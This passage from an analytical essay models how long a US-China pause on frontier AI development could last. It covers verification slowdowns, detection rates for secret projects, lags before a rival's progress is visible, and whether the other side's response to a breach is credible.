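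| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

When monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts for nearly all 36 months. A breach that began after month 31.8 could not succeed before the leader's scheduled restart.

In matched safety research, the follower does as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors confirm it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Both countries then value the pause more, so they are less tempted to cheat and are willing to pay for more monitoring. The follower still takes as long to catch up, but a shorter window is enough.

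In the last row of the table, a follower with the leader's compute catches up in 4.4 months, because it relies on its own research, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. Half-price monitoring would let such close rivals begin a pause, but we calculate that the pause would be supportable for only about five months. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find the temptation to race strongest between near-equals, though for another reason. In their model, a country that is almost level with its rival has a good chance of winning if it cuts corners on safety.

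These dates are not forecasts, because the inputs are illustrative, as Gan says repeatedly. The values that the countries place on survival or control are not based on evidence. The six-month lag is realistic, since Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by four to eight months. But the 12-month catch-up time is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the discovery rates and their price are invented. When Gan replaces the game's risks with those of a milder version of the simulated scenario, in which a race ends in catastrophe 28% of the time, cooperation is supportable for only a few days.

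The model also assumes that falling behind temporarily is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, for example to weaken the leader before then. The more dependable result is that, in every variant with a window at the start, the window is shorter two years later.

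### A fixed slowdown wears off

Verification could lengthen the window by slowing the secret project. Gan's equations show how long the benefit would last. Suppose a check on data centres halves the useful compute that the follower gets from its chips, and it can't obtain more. Its compute doubles every six months, so at any date it can do only what it could have done six months earlier without the check. In general,

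months gained = doubling time of compute × log₂(slowdown)

where the slowdown is the factor by which useful compute falls. A twofold slowdown moves the last supportable month from 18.9 to 24.9. A fourfold slowdown gains 12 months, which is enough to cover the rest of the 36-month pause. If compute doubles every three months, the twofold slowdown gains only three months and moves the date from 10.9 to 13.9 (our calculations).

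A longer pause needs a far larger slowdown. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the US and China, includes a five-year pause. With Gan's other inputs, a single slowdown would have to be about fiftyfold to keep cooperation supportable for that long. Alternatively, if compute doubled no faster than every 17 months, cooperation would be supportable for the whole five years without any slowdown (our calculations). If compute stopped growing, the follower would need at least 12 months to catch up at any point in the pause.

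Designers of a time penalty therefore have to renew it or limit chip growth. To renew it, they must find another twofold slowdown each time the evader's compute doubles, and verifiers will eventually run out of new checks. Limiting chip growth preserves the slowdowns already in place.

Better algorithms also weaken a slowdown. At the rates Rahman assumes for a treaty, chips and spending would double compute only about every eight years. But algorithms would still improve by 50% a year, so effective compute would double about every 17 months (our calculation). At that rate, a five-year pause would only just be supportable.

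### When rivals can't see each other's progress

The time available to respond also depends on how long a developer can keep its progress hidden. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two AI companies that can either race or advance only as fast as safety research does. If the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each company sees its rival's new capabilities only after a fixed lag, when the rival releases them.

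A company that breaks ranks can race unseen for the length of the lag. Its rival then races too, but both now move at top speed, so the rival never makes up the lost ground:

lasting lead = lag × (1 − pace of safety research)

If safety research moves at half of top speed, a six-month lag gives the cheater a permanent lead equal to three months of full-speed work (our calculation).

A longer lag therefore makes it more attractive to abandon restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is moderate, the companies can hold back only up to a certain lag, beyond which each prefers to race. When the risk is low enough, they can't sustain restraint however short the lag is, while at high enough risk they can hold back whatever the lag, because neither wants to get ahead of safety research even if its rival would never know.

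A slowdown reduces the lead a cheater can gain while hidden. If secrecy limits the cheater to three-quarters of top speed, the six-month lag gives it a lead of one and a half months instead of three. Halving the lag to three months would have the same effect. If secrecy slows the cheater to the pace of safety research, it gains no lead. These are our own calculations, which extend the model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by disclosing internal progress before release, or by letting in outside evaluators such as METR. Anthropic has hosted METR, but the public report was redacted, so rivals learned much less than the evaluators did. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profit, but they think the model may also apply to the US and China.

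### The odds of escaping discovery

Suppose that inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies together discover a secret project at a rate of 3% a month, whatever its size. Using the same exponential formula as for a hidden project under a treaty, we calculate that a six-month project has an 84% chance of finishing undetected, and a 24-month project 49%. Reducing the six-month project's chance to 49% through monitoring alone would require quadrupling the detection rate. A time penalty that makes the project take four times as long achieves the same reduction without better monitoring.

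However, a discovery in the last week is of little use. If others need several months to act, they must find the project at least that long before the end. The table shows our calculations of the chance that they find it early enough.

| Time others need to act | 6-month project | 12-month project | 24-month project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 30% | 51% |
| 2 months | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| 4 months | 6% | 21% | 45% |
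| 6 months | 0% | 16% | 42% |

The longer project is about three times as likely as the six-month one to be found at all. If governments take four months to respond, the longer project is nearly eight times as likely to be found early enough for them to respond before it finishes. A time penalty therefore helps most when governments are slow to respond.

Four months is a plausible delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing, because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If the leader in Gan's example had to wait out that notice period before restarting, cooperation could be sustained only until about month four, rather than month 18.9 (our estimate from Gan's figures).

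The constant 3% is a simplification that favours delay, because some checks, such as a power meter, add little after the first day.

### If nobody responds

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that governments worried too much about detection and too little about what would follow it. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), written for RAND, he concluded that the risk of detection deters a country only if it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that a country may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

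Iklé distinguished responses that punish from responses that only restore the situation that existed before the agreement. He expected restoration to deter poorly, because a country caught cheating ends up no worse off than if it had never signed. The response in Gan's game is restoration, since the leader resumes the race. It deters only because both countries prefer the pause to a race, so a government that never valued the pause would lose nothing by being caught.

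Punishment would help a great deal if it were certain. Suppose sanctions lower a discovered cheater's payoff by another 1.0, to zero, without lowering the payoff of the country that imposes them. The critical window then falls from 6.89 to 4.4 months, and cooperation can be sustained until about month 30 (our calculation).

But the injured country may not want to respond. If it believes that a race is likely to end in catastrophe, restarting its own programme could be worse than letting the cheater win. This happens in Gan's model when the game uses the simulation's own risks, with an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race. The leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breach. A race becomes safe enough for the threat to work only after six months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

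Other countries may hesitate too. Roberts observes that governments rarely join in enforcing an agreement when the breach doesn't threaten them, and that disputing the evidence can be easier than acting on it. They could easily dispute an alarm from a power meter, since permitted work can also set it off. Finke expects that if an agreement's members have no technical means of halting each other's AI development, their main reason to comply will be the damage cheating would do to their reputations.

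We can quantify the objection by supposing that others respond to a timely discovery only some of the time. With Gan's payoffs, a 12-month window and the most monitoring the countries will pay for, the follower will cheat unless it expects a response at least 65% of the time. A time penalty that doubled the window to 24 months would lower that threshold to 43%. If the follower expects a response less than 32% of the time, it gains by cheating even if discovery is certain, so no delay can deter it (our calculations).
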